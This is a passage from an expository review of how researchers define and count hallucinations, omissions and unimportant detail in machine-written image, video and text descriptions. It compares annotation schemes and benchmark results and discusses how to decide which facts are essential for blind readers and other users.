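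Even "object hallucination" varies in scope. In *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), it includes wrong properties, behaviours and relations between objects. Li, Chen and colleagues have separate categories for wrong attributes and wrong relations. If a kitchen has a dog and the description gets its colour wrong, the error is an object hallucination only under the first survey's definition.

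*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* defines hallucination in two ways. The first definition includes wrongly classified objects. The second, which appears in the description of how the researchers assigned the labels, excludes an object that is "simply a misclassification of another object". A rug described as a dog is therefore a hallucination under the first definition and a recognition error under the second. To tell hallucinations from recognition errors, the researchers asked the model follow-up questions about particular places in the image. They used the same method to sort missing objects into those the model had not detected, those it had misidentified and those it had recognised but left out.

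Image generation reverses the roles, so the user's prompt is the source and the picture is the output. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) traces the word "hallucination" to work on sharpening low-resolution images, where inventing plausible detail was useful. Its meaning has since shifted to how well an image matches its prompt, and researchers disagree about whether a missing object counts as a hallucination.

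Some schemes count omission as a type of hallucination. *ViBe* (2024), a benchmark of generated videos, lists "omission error" as one of its five types. One example is a video with no blue flowers, although the prompt asked for them. Annotators chose only the most prominent type for each video and took 2.25 seconds on average, so the counts probably miss many lesser faults.

Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, also count omission as a hallucination. They studied a system that inserts products, such as a sofa, into a new background. They found hallucinations in 81% of the 1,269 images they labelled by hand, but that figure includes "object omission", the complete absence of an object that the instructions required. This is one of their five types and accounts for only 69 of the 1,502 labels. Unwanted extra objects, which most people would regard as the plainest hallucinations,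 come under "spatial and instructional fidelity". That category has 402 labels and also includes misplaced objects and old objects that the system failed to replace.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, argue for the opposite division. They call a missing requested object an alignment error, and use "hallucination" for what the model adds beyond the prompt, such as oranges when the prompt is "a bowl of apples". In their terms, the prompt sets a lower bound on the image's content, and a check for hallucination sets an upper bound. This is close to the difference between omissions and hallucinations in the sets, with the prompt as the source.

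The upper bound is hard to apply to attributes. Kasaei and Rohban count any attribute that the prompt does not imply as a hallucination. Read literally, their definition makes every picture of a wedding cake a hallucination, because the cake must have some shape and colour. Their real concern seems to be that models make the same choice every time, such as always drawing "a doctor" as a man in a white coat. An annotator cannot see that pattern in a single picture.

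### Comparing rates across schemes

The table shows how each scheme classifies the three kinds of content. In the last three rows, the source is the user's prompt, plus reference images for *VIGIL*.

| Scheme | Missing content | Unsupported content | Supported but unimportant content | No separate label for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyTope | omission | inaccuracy | addition | (has all three) |
| Huidrom and Belz | omission | addition or substitution | no label | saliency errors |
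| Jiang and colleagues | omission | extraness | extraness, if the reference leaves it out | hallucinations, saliency errors |
| Sai Teja and colleagues | omission | hallucination or irrelevance | perhaps irrelevance | saliency errors |
| *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* | object blindness | mainly semantic drift or prior bias | object blindness, if it replaces the main object | omissions, saliency errors |
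| *video-SALMONN 2* | missing event | incorrect or hallucinated event | hallucinated event, if not on the list | saliency errors |
| *NOAH* | omission | hallucination | no label for minor details | saliency errors |
| *ZINA* | no label | six types of hallucination | no label | omissions, saliency errors |
| *ViBe* | omission error, a type of hallucination | other types of hallucination | no label | saliency errors |
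| Wojciechowicz and colleagues | object omission, a type of hallucination | other types of hallucination | no label | saliency errors |
| Kasaei and Rohban | alignment error | hallucination | no label | saliency errors |

Error rates also depend on the denominator. One of the four claims in the kitchen description is a hallucination, so its rate per claim is 25%. *video-SALMONN 2* divides by the number of listed events instead. If each fact counts as an event and the list contains only the fire, the towel and the child, the description misses two of the three events, a rate of 67%. The tiles, the clock and the dog are not on the list, so all three count as hallucinations. Dividing them by the three listed events gives a hallucination rate of 100% and a total error rate of 167%. If the list also included the tiles and the clock, the same description would have a missing rate of 40%, a hallucination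 rate of 20% and a total error rate of 60%.

Error counts are safest to compare between systems that the same annotators checked with the same rules on the same kind of input. Huidrom and colleagues found 0.31 additions per input triple for two language models and 0.18 for three rule-based systems. This comparison is fair, but it rests on 30 texts per system, and the language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date. Comparing additions with omissions in the same study is less safe, because annotators mark a missing triple as three omissions (subject, predicate and object), whereas an addition is a stretch of words of any length.

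Different schemes can sometimes be made to cover the same errors by combining or excluding labels. Adding Sai Teja and colleagues' irrelevance errors to their hallucinations gives an upper limit on unsupported content, and subtracting the 69 omissions from the *VIGIL* labels removes errors that other researchers would not call hallucinations. Splitting a label is harder. The *VIGIL* totals do not show how many of the 402 spatial and instructional errors were unwanted objects, so counting them would require going back to the annotators' written explanations. If a scheme has no label for unimportant content, counting it requires annotating the texts again.

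Error rates from different schemes are not comparable just because the error categories share a name. An "addition" in PolyTope must come from the source, but in Huidrom and Belz's scheme it must not, so no error could count as an addition in both.

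## What separate labels reveal that one score hides

Separate labels are worth collecting only if they reveal something a single score hides. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using CaptionBench, a set of captions that six models wrote for 196 short video clips, half of which last ten seconds or less.

Each caption has two parts. The overview describes the whole clip in one paragraph, and the timeline describes it again in about four windows of a few seconds each. Annotators watched the clip and judged the overview and each window separately. If they rejected a text, they corrected it and tagged it with one or more labels from a fixed list. They judged 1,144 captions and 4,672 windows.

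CaptionBench's list has one label for important omissions and several for claims that the video contradicts or does not support. It has no label for true but unimportant detail, and annotators were instructed to preserve accurate wording, so a caption of the burning kitchen could still mention the blue tiles. CaptionBench can therefore be used to test whether omissions should be separated from hallucinations, but not whether unimportant detail needs a third category.

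### Two models with similar accuracy

Khedia and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of overviews that annotators accepted exactly as written. On the 172 clips with verdicts for all six models, accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 72.7%. The two lowest-scoring models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, were 4.6 points apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
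| Overviews accepted | 58.7% | 54.1% |
| Windows accepted | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| Captions with a factual error | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Captions with an important omission | 23.9% | 19.3% |
| Captions with a segmentation error (badly placed windows) | 18.1% | 6.8% |
| Window corrections that lengthened the text by over 5% | 65% | 50% |

Khedia and colleagues describe the two profiles as nearly opposite. That is fair for factual and segmentation errors, where the gaps are wide. But the gap in omissions is only 4.6 points, and with about 190 captions per model it could easily be due to chance. Gemini's captions were also the shortest of the six models', and annotators usually had to lengthen them, which makes it more believable that Gemini leaves more out.

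Their other example is weaker evidence for labels. Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2 had almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.1%), but 5.8% of Qwen3.8-Max's captions had at least one window that needed a near-total rewrite, compared with 16.3% of Muse Spark's. An evaluator could have found a difference without labels by using a better single score, the share of windows that annotators accepted, which was 80.7% for Qwen3.8-Max and 68.4% for Muse Spark. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B are level on both accuracy and acceptance, so only the labels distinguish them.

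Some single scores are even less informative. BLEU-4, a popular automatic metric, counts the short runs of words that a caption shares with reference texts. If you pick one accepted and one rejected overview at random, the accepted one scores higher on BLEU-4 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

### How often each error occurs and how much rewriting it needs

The table pools all six models. A rewrite is near-total if the corrected window's similarity to the original is below 0.55, where 1 means identical.

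| Label | Overviews with it | Captions with it in any window | Window corrections that were near-total rewrites | Captions per 100 with such a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% | 16.0% | 7.5 |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% | 5.5% | 1.6 |
| Camera error (camera movement mistaken for movement in the scene) | 2.7% | 12.8% | 21.6% | 4.1 |
| Unsupported inference (such as an emotion or a motive) | 2.4% | 4.9% | 19.0% | 1.2 |
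| Temporal error (wrong order or timing) | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0% | 0 |

Annotators judged segmentation once per caption and found errors in 13.4%.

Camera errors are less common than omissions but lead to more near-total rewrites. A count of errors would not show this difference, which matters to anyone who has to correct captions. However, the similarity measure makes omissions look minor. It doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both texts. If an annotator adds 100 characters to a 100-character description and changes nothing else, the similarity is 200/300, or 0.67. They would have to add more than 160 characters before the correction counted as a near-total rewrite. Adding "a pan is on fire" to the kitchen description would be a tiny edit, even though it would be the most important fact there.

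Khedia and colleagues acknowledge that edit size differs from severity, since changing one word can reverse a claim. They also did not time the corrections, so it is unclear whether camera errors take longer to fix.

### What changes when annotators read more closely

The same annotators recorded every kind of error more often in the same captions when they read window by window. The share of captions with a recorded omission rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, and the share with a camera error rose from 2.7% to 12.8%.

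Part of the increase in camera errors comes from the form. Each window has a field for the camera's behaviour, so the model has to describe it, whereas an overview can leave it out. Khedia and colleagues also suggest that annotators let small errors pass if a paragraph reads well as a whole. Shorter units may also contribute to omissions by changing what is essential. An action that can be left out of a summary of the clip may be the main event of a three-second window.

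An annotator who accepts a caption's overview may therefore still find errors in the rest of it. Of the overviews that annotators accepted, 35% belonged to captions in which the same annotator rejected at least one window. Some comparisons between error types also change more than others depending on whether annotators read overviews or windows. In both, about twice as many captions had factual errors as had omissions. But more than four times as many captions had omissions as had camera errors in the overviews, and only 1.4 times as many in the windows. A profile that lists camera errors as a minor problem may only reflect how the annotators read.

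### One mistake with eight labels

In a nine-second clip, small dark balls lie scattered on a white surface while the camera moves forward. According to Khedia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the camera as still at first, then as turning right. The balls drift outwards in the picture, which would mean they were rolling towards the viewer if the camera were still, so the model wrote that they were. The annotator corrected the description to say that the balls roll away.

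The instructions included a precedence rule to tag only the camera error when a misread camera movement causes a factual error. The annotator tagged both, in the overview and in all three windows, so one mistake produced eight labels instead of the four the rule allowed. The same slip occurred elsewhere, and in total 92 of the 305 windows with a camera label also had a factual label. Removing the extra labels does not change the increase in camera errors between the two readings, but a profile built from the recorded labels counts some mistakes twice.

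In the corrected overview, the camera also pans to follow the balls, which is hard to reconcile with the description of it moving forward. A second person had reviewed the annotation and left it unchanged.

That review is the only check on the labels. The reviewer changed the overview verdict on 20 of 1,143 captions, but had seen the annotator's work, so the review cannot show whether two people working independently would choose the same labels. Annotators also differed in strictness. After allowing for sampling noise, rejection rates varied about as much between annotators (a standard deviation of 7.3 points) as between models (7.1). The main accuracy gaps remained after adjusting for this. Khedia and colleagues work for Deccan AI, a data-annotation company with a commercial interest in the conclusion that detailed human correction is worth buying.

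### Do omissions and false claims rise together?

Evaluators could estimate a model's omission rate from its false-claim rate, or the reverse, only if the two were consistently related. Across six models, the rates had a correlation of −0.02 in the CaptionBench windows and 0.71 in the overviews. Neither figure suggests that models that omit more make fewer false claims, though six models are too few to settle the question.

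Khedia and colleagues warn that looking only at rejected windows would make omissions seem to protect against factual errors. Annotators recorded labels only when they rejected a window. Suppose that, of 100 windows, 20 have an omission, 20 have a factual error, and the two are unrelated, so four windows have both. Annotators reject the 36 windows with at least one of the two. Only four of the 20 rejected windows with an omission also have a factual error. But all 16 rejected windows without an omission have one, because otherwise the annotators would have accepted them.

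In the real data, the correlation between the two labels was −0.52 among rejected windows and −0.01 among all windows. The second figure is uncertain because nobody labelled the accepted windows. Huidrom and colleagues found that omissions and additions rise together, but their rules counted each wrong word as both.

### Which errors do the most harm

The strongest evidence for counting omissions separately comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested the advice of 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had consulted a specialist. Physicians had already rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by the harm of taking or not taking them, so a model could do harm by recommending a bad action or leaving out a necessary one. Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones.

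Omissions also made up 63.9% of the severe errors made by a program that picked actions at random, so much of the 76.6% comes from the cases and the list of actions rather than from how language models behave. In a later version of the study, with newer models, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones.

Wu and colleagues also tested a program that always reassured the patient and recommended nothing else. It made 29 severe errors across the 100 cases, while the best models made 12 to 15. An evaluator who looked only for bad recommendations would find very little wrong with it.

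These omissions differ somewhat from those in a caption or a summary, because the missing item is an action that experts would recommend, and it need not appear anywhere in the patient's record. The study shows that a missing item can be worse than a wrong one, but not how often this is true of texts that describe a source.

It does measure something close to saliency errors, which CaptionBench cannot. A model's "restraint" score falls when the model recommends actions that the physicians rated as neither clearly helpful nor clearly harmful. Its "completeness" score is the share of cases in which the model recommended every action whose absence would cause at least moderate harm. Across 177 single models and combinations of models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.69, so systems that recommended fewer doubtful actions also tended to miss more of what patients needed. Overall safety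 was highest at intermediate levels of restraint.

In *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, GPT-5.2 did less harm than Mistral Large through what it said (0.09 against 0.61, where higher is worse) but more through what it left out (1.13 against 0.86). Which model is safer depends on how much weight each kind of harm gets. Opus assigned the scores, but it was also one of the six models tested and had the lowest omission score.

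In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post from February 2026, Reiter argues that researchers on text generation neglect omissions. He searched the papers of two large conferences held in 2025. At the first, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission. At the second, 64 mentioned hallucination and one mentioned omission. A keyword search can miss papers that call omissions "missing content" or measure "recall", but the gap is too large for vocabulary to explain all of it. Reiter suspects that researchers prefer hallucinations because they are easier to detect. He also cites Wu and colleagues as finding that most of the models' mistakes were omissions. That is true of the severe errors, but omissions were only half of all the harmful ones.

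### Severity within a single label

Separate labels can still hide differences in severity. In *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020) took seven photos and wrote four wrong Chinese descriptions of each, changing a single character of a correct description to alter the person's age, gender, type of clothing or clothing colour. For example, a man in a yellow shirt became a boy, a woman, a man in a yellow coat or a man in a purple shirt. Sixty-one sighted participants saw each photo with the correct and the wrong description, and rated the wrong one from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

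| Wrong detail | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Age | 50.6 |
| Type of clothing | 45.9 |
| Gender | 41.0 |
| Colour of clothing | 36.5 |

Errors in age, gender, clothing type and clothing colour are all hallucinations, and all are factual errors in CaptionBench's terms. Yet participants rated wrong colours 14 points lower than wrong ages. They also rated age errors significantly higher than gender errors, and errors in clothing type higher than errors in clothing colour. *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English* (Heracleous, 2022) repeated the experiment with English speakers and again found that severity depends on the type of error.

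Each type of error could be given a weight, but the experiment also shows that intuition can be a poor guide to choosing the weights. Van Miltenburg and colleagues predicted that the wrong type of clothing would be worse than the wrong colour, but found the reverse. They now suspect that wrong colours annoyed people because they are obvious at a glance.

That reason would not apply to a blind reader, and the experiment had no blind participants. Participants also had no task that depended on the description, and such a task could change how much each detail matters. Van Miltenburg and colleagues question whether weights based on such ratings would measure quality or only people's biases. The experiment did not include omissions, so it gives no basis for weighing an omission, such as a missing fire, against a hallucination, such as an invented dog.

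### Why readers without the source miss omissions

A blind user who knows that no dog lives in the house can recognize a dog in the description as a hallucination without seeing the photo. But if the description omits a fire, they can notice the omission only if they already expected a fire to be mentioned.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. When participants had only one description of an image, they flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image. They rated these descriptions 5.78 out of 7 for reliability, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images.

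Participants flagged 13 of the 24 claims for lack of detail. One objected that a description of a medicine left out the dosage and ingredients. Another knew that an image was a graph and wondered why the description didn't mention the x-axis. Both could notice what was missing because they knew that medicines have dosages and graphs usually have axes. A reader would be less likely to notice that a description of a kitchen left out a fire, because kitchens are not usually on fire.

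Chen and colleagues then tested a system that collects nine descriptions from three models and points out where they disagree. Participants flagged 2.62 claims per image with it, nearly five times as many as without it. The system works well for hallucinations because different models are unlikely to invent the same detail. It can also expose an omission, but only if at least one model mentions the missing fact. Even then, if eight descriptions leave out a fire and one reports it, the reader may distrust the one that is right. One participant needed to know what a graph's axes were, but only one description mentioned them, and he was unsure whether to believe it. Another flagged a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it.

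The study barely covers omissions, although its introduction lists missing content, such as a warning label on a medicine, among the errors that these models make. The task covered only claims that were incorrect, speculative or opinionated, and the researchers classed the comment "I feel like something's missing" as irrelevant. User complaints are likely to undercount omissions in the same way, so a developer who relies on complaints needs someone with access to the source to check for omissions.

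### The case for fewer labels

More labels take more work. Judging the CaptionBench windows required about four times as many verdicts as judging the overviews, and annotators also had to label each rejection. Every new label also creates a boundary that annotators can draw differently, as they did between camera errors and factual errors. Without independent double annotation, Khedia and colleagues cannot show that their profiles are as reliable as an accept-or-reject verdict.

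Splitting errors by label also leaves less data for each comparison. Only 11 captions had a temporal error in any window, which is too few to compare six models. Six labels and 15 pairs of models give 90 possible comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold four or five would look significant even if the models were equally good. Khedia and colleagues correct for this when they compare accuracy but not when they compare profiles. On a rough calculation that treats captions as independent, the gaps in factual and segmentation errors between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B remain significant after correcting for 15 comparisons but not for 90.

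The extra detail may not change a decision either. Someone choosing a captioning model from the six would probably pick Qwen3.8-Max, whatever the method. It had the highest accuracy on overviews and windows, the fewest near-total rewrites and the fewest factual errors. Two models had clearly lower measured omission rates, but the largest gap was under three points. Khedia and colleagues suggest that developers could use the profiles to choose training data. Models that omit details would get complete captions, and models that generate false claims would get pairs of wrong and corrected claims. They have not tested this.

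The objection is strongest when the only decision is which model to buy. Someone improving a system needs to know which way it errs, and Wu and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. They changed the instructions of several models to make them recommend more or less. When the models recommended more, GPT-5, which had been relatively restrained, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been less restrained, became less safe. A developer who knew only the two models' safety scores could not have told which one needed the change.

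## Deciding what is essential

The kitchen example includes a list of essential facts, but evaluators of real descriptions have to write their own. They can start from what stands out in the image, what people choose to mention, what people rate as important, or what professional guidelines require.

### What stands out in the picture

Researchers who study how people describe scenes distinguish three kinds of salience. Perceptual salience comes from how something looks, such as how much of the image it fills. Inherent salience comes from what something is, and is high for people and animals. Relational salience comes from how things interact, as when a person uses an object. In the kitchen, the tiles have perceptual salience and the child has inherent salience. The towel has little of either but gains relational salience when someone reaches for it.

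Researchers studied how each kind of salience affects descriptions, first by comparing captions of natural photos written by people and by AI models. They looked at how early a caption mentions something and how prominent its grammatical role is (the subject of a sentence is more prominent than an aside). The models' captions were similar enough to people's that the researchers used only models in the next experiment. For that experiment, they used an image-editing program to make pairs of photos that differed in how salient one target was. When the target had higher perceptual or relational salience, the models mentioned it earlier and in a more prominent role. The size of the effect varied with the type of target, and the pattern was different for targets that were people or animals.

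*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) makes replacing people with models look less safe. The paper measures an object's importance by erasing it from the photo. People or models describe both versions, and a program turns each description into a vector. The object's score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the two sets of descriptions. If erasing the fire lowers the similarity to 0.6 and erasing the clock lowers it only to 0.95, the fire scores 0.4 and the clock scores 0.05.

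Wen and colleagues collected 16,603 descriptions of 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions from 227 people. When they split the people into two groups, the groups' descriptions indicated the same most important object in 73% of scenes. The 19 models they tested matched the human choice in 57% to 65% of scenes, whereas guessing among each scene's three to six candidates would match it in about 25%. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to objects that were large, central or high in contrast, and less to whether a person was present.

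One scene contains a large white bird and a small fishing rod. People's descriptions changed most when the rod disappeared, because the fishing equipment then looked like "a bunch of trash". None of the 19 models ranked the rod first. Programs that use only the image to predict which objects people find prominent did even worse than the models, scoring 35% to 48%.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Where It Counts*, use a program of this kind to decide what captions for people with low vision should mention first. The program marks the salient regions of a photo, and the researchers rank each detected object by the average salience inside its bounding box. A language model then writes a caption mentioning the objects in that order. Their aim is sensible, since someone crossing a road needs to hear about the crosswalk before the bicycle.

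The ranking is a doubtful way to achieve it, because the program draws on data about where people look. Liang and colleagues point out that a sighted person may ignore an obstacle on the ground that could trip someone with low vision. In one of their kitchen captions, two cats are "the most prominent elements", which may well be true of the photo but doesn't help anyone know whether the stove is on. Low-vision participants did check the annotations, which is not the case for most captioning datasets.

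A prominence ranking also omits anything missing from the list of candidates. One of Liang and colleagues' three datasets uses the object boxes from COCO, a standard image collection that has a category for clocks but none for pans, towels or flames. Wen and colleagues exclude walls and other background, so they would not score the kitchen tiles.

*Revisiting Salient Object Detection from an Observer-Centric Perspective* (2026) does not assume a single correct answer about what is salient. It describes a procedure in which a language model is given a marked object and writes two or three descriptions of people likely to prefer it. Almost anything in a kitchen, including the tiles, could interest someone. Because the model invents these people, the descriptions show what readers might want, which may differ from what they actually want.

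### What people choose to mention

Another approach is to infer importance from short texts that people have already written, such as summaries. Zeldes and Lin (2025), in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, reason that a writer with little space will struggle to summarise a document without mentioning the things that matter most in it. One summary is weak evidence, because its writer may include a trivial detail or forget something important. Zeldes and Lin therefore use five summaries and score each person, object or idea from 0 to 5 by how many mention it.

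The same method works on descriptions of a photo. Suppose five volunteers each describe the kitchen in one sentence.

| Fact | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pan is on fire | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| A person reaches for a towel | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| A child stands in the doorway | no | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| The tiles are blue | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
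| The clock shows ten past four | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |

These scores can serve as weights. They add up to 12. The system's description conveys the towel and the tiles, which are worth 5 points together, so it covers 42% of what the volunteers thought worth mentioning. It loses more points for omitting the fire than for omitting the child. But it now gains a point for the tiles, because Eve happened to mention them. An evaluator who wants to count saliency errors still has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off of three mentions makes the child surplus along with the tiles, and lowering it to two makes the child essential again.

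In *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) applied graded salience to propositions, which are similar to claims. They split 32 English documents from 16 genres into 3,779 propositions, mostly single clauses, and matched each one against five summaries. Two annotators agreed on 93% of the matches, but because about 90% of propositions are not salient, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.65.

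Kappa rose to 0.84 under the most lenient rules, which ignored disagreements over loose matches and accepted either of two propositions that supplied the same information. For example, one document lists the members of a family, and its summary refers to them only as "a family". The annotators disagreed about which of two clauses about the mother supplied that information. Matching people and objects is much easier. Zeldes and Lin report a kappa of 0.98 on whether a given entity appears in a summary.

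Both kappas measure whether annotators agree about what a summary contains, not whether the people who wrote the summaries agreed about what was important. The evidence for that second kind of agreement is weaker. Of the propositions that appeared in any summary, the largest group appeared in only one. Excluding entities that no summary mentioned, the largest group of entities appeared in all five. Writers seem to agree more on who and what a text is about than on which facts about them to include. This complicates counting omissions, because "there is a pan" and "the pan is on fire" mention the same object but state different facts.

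There is also no obvious way to avoid collecting summaries. Zeldes and colleagues used a proposition's length, position and role in the document's structure to try to predict whether it would appear in at least one summary. Their statistical model was right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for always guessing "no".

Adding more writers would average out individual whims like Eve's, but not a bias that all the writers share. If five sighted volunteers never mention that the floor is wet, because they would see it and step around it, the wet floor scores 0 however much a blind reader needs to know about it. For most of the documents in Zeldes and Lin's collection, language models drafted four of the five summaries, and people then corrected the drafts. That is cheaper, but if an evaluator uses such scores to test a similar model, the tendencies it shares with those models partly determine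 what counts as essential.

### Asking people what matters

Evaluators can also ask people to rate importance directly. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts to rate questions that a summary might answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?", from 1 (least important) to 5 (most important). Each expert rated the questions for one type of text. The researchers then measured how similarly pairs of experts ranked the questions, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

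| Type of text | Experts | Questions | Average correlation between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 5 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 3 | 21 | 0.46 |
| "Related work" sections in computational linguistics | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Discussion sections in astrophysics | 5 | 13 | 0.16 |

Trienes and colleagues suggest that experts agree more about what is essential when their field has conventions for summaries. All three physicians rated the question about a trial's significant statistical results 5. For a question about the broader context of an astrophysics study, two experts gave 1, two gave 3 and one gave 4. One reason for a low rating was that experts can fill in the context themselves, so the raters partly disagreed about who the reader is.

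Language models rated the same questions. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.32 with the experts', and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.53. Trienes and colleagues call this weak to moderate, but it needs comparing with how well the experts agreed among themselves, which averages 0.37 across the four types of text. By that standard GPT-4o did rather well, and the low correlations say as much about the task as about the models. (All the models date from 2024 or earlier.)

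What a model rates as important can differ from what it includes in a summary. To measure what it includes, Trienes and colleagues asked for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and checked which questions each one answered. If the full answer to a question contains four claims and a summary entails three of them, the question scores 0.75. The questions that still score high in very short summaries are those the model treats as most important.

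The priorities in each model's summaries were almost identical from one run to the next (an average correlation of 0.98), but they correlated at only 0.33 with the model's own ratings of importance and 0.24 with the experts'. The models gave the trials' statistical results an average rating of 4.0, but the priority these results received in the summaries was equivalent to about 2.5 on the same scale. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's summaries will match its ratings. Trienes and colleagues warn that the experts' ratings may not reflect how they would write a summary either, and so should not count as a gold standard.

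In the kitchen example, the greater problem is the source of the questions. Trienes and colleagues had a language model derive them from existing summaries and kept those that could be answered from most documents of that type. A similar list for kitchen photos might include which appliances are visible and whether anyone is present, but probably not whether anything is on fire, because most kitchens are not on fire.

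Questions from actual users are a better starting point, though they have the same gap. Gonzalez Penuela and Arias-Russi (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a system that finds earlier photos resembling the new one, looks up what blind and low-vision people asked about them, and uses those questions to guide the description. Three labellers judged that these descriptions answered the user's question in 70 of 92 cases, but preferred them to ordinary descriptions in only 50 of 92 comparisons. Past questions capture routine needs well but can miss rare events such as a fire.

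### One scale for too little and too much

People who describe videos professionally have guidelines on what to include. Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, turned such guidelines into a rating framework for audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Blind professionals helped to shape it. One of its six scales, "Prioritized", covers the choice of content:

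| Score | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | nothing needed is missing | no wasted words |
| 4 | very small details missing | slightly wordy or vague in places |
| 3 | some visual details undescribed during pauses | extra information reduces clarity |
| 2 | some important details missing | too many unneeded or vague details |
| 1 | major gaps in essential information | distracting detail throughout |

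A description needs only one of the two faults to get any score below 5. The kitchen description would get a 1 because it leaves out the fire. A description that includes the fire, the towel and the child, followed by two minutes about the tiles, could also get a 1. Both could get the same score even though a writer would have to add facts to the first and cut facts from the second.

This happened in the study itself. One description of a *Star Wars* trailer got a 4 from a human rater and a 4 from the model LLaMA 3.2. The human thought that it should have named Leia instead of describing a woman with braided hair. The model's complaint was that the description "sometimes focuses too much on minor details". An analysis of the scores alone would record perfect agreement between two raters with different objections. (The experts had given the description a 5.)

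The scale also covers how specific the wording is, so "Harry runs into the forest" scores higher than "a boy runs into the forest". Naming Leia, too, is more a matter of specificity than of leaving out or adding a fact. The scale therefore combines at least three faults, and it has no rule for a description with several of them.

Do and colleagues had three accessibility experts rate 30 descriptions of ten videos, then compared the experts' scores with those of 25 other people and 19 models. Overall, the other people's scores were only slightly closer to the experts' than the models' scores were. The models' reasons were often too vague to act on, so they could not supply the missing information about which fault had occurred. No blind viewers took part in the main rating, although the descriptions are meant for them.

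There is some justification for a single scale here, because narration usually has to fit into pauses in the dialogue. A sentence about the tiles may take the place of one about the fire, so a rater can reasonably judge how well the describer used the time. Raters also found six scales tiring, and splitting this one would make seven. An easier fix would be to keep the scale and add a box for "too little", "too much" or both.

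### How the reader, question and length move the boundary

None of these methods produces a list that works for every reader. The table scores the same kitchen description (the towel, the tiles, the clock and the dog) in four situations. The second column shows one reasonable choice of essential facts.

| Situation | Essential facts | Omissions | Saliency errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
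| A blind person asks for a description | fire, towel, child | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same person asks "Where is my daughter?" | fire, child | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The description can have only five words | fire | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| An insurer is documenting the room | fire, tiles, clock | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The towel is essential only in the first of the four situations. The clock and the tiles are surplus in that situation but essential for the insurer, who needs to record the time and what the room looked like.

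With a five-word limit, keeping the child on the list means that even the best possible description ("A pan is on fire") contains an omission, which seems unfair to the system. But if the child comes off the list, the score no longer shows that the limit has kept something important from the reader. Graded scores help because an evaluator can rank the facts once and take as many from the top as the limit allows. A low score then means the system included less important facts than it could have, and the facts below the cut-off are those the reader loses because of the limit.

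Readers want different things even when the task looks the same. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, one participant wanted to know how large a mug's handle was compared with its body, while another preferred quick answers. *ViDscribe* (2026) reports that eight blind and low-vision people often customised the audio descriptions of online videos, and found the customised versions more effective, enjoyable and immersive than the defaults. Do and colleagues accept that preferences vary, but argue that evaluators first need a reliable measure of basic quality, since customising a bad description doesn't help much.

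The system could also leave the choice to the reader. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) argued for a short summary followed by details on request. This suits the tiles, since a user who wants to match paint can ask about them. But many participants in the diary study avoided follow-up questions because asking took time or because they felt awkward speaking to their phone in public. The summary also still has to mention the fire, since a user who doesn't suspect one won't ask about it.

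### When the request is for everything

Some researchers want descriptions to include as much as possible. *Panoptic Captioning* (2025) sets the goal of writing a text equivalent to the image, with every entity, its location and attributes, the relationships between entities, and the overall state of the image. By this standard, everything in the image is essential, so the description should mention the blue tiles, and leaving out the drawer handles would be an omission.

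Another reason not to penalise extra detail is that evaluators often identify it badly. *Describe Anything* (2025) reports that its captioning system lost marks on a hallucination test for correctly describing a person's gestures and expression, because the reference caption did not mention them. Systems trained with penalties like this learn to write less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model that scores the captions not to penalise a correct detail merely because the reference lacks it.

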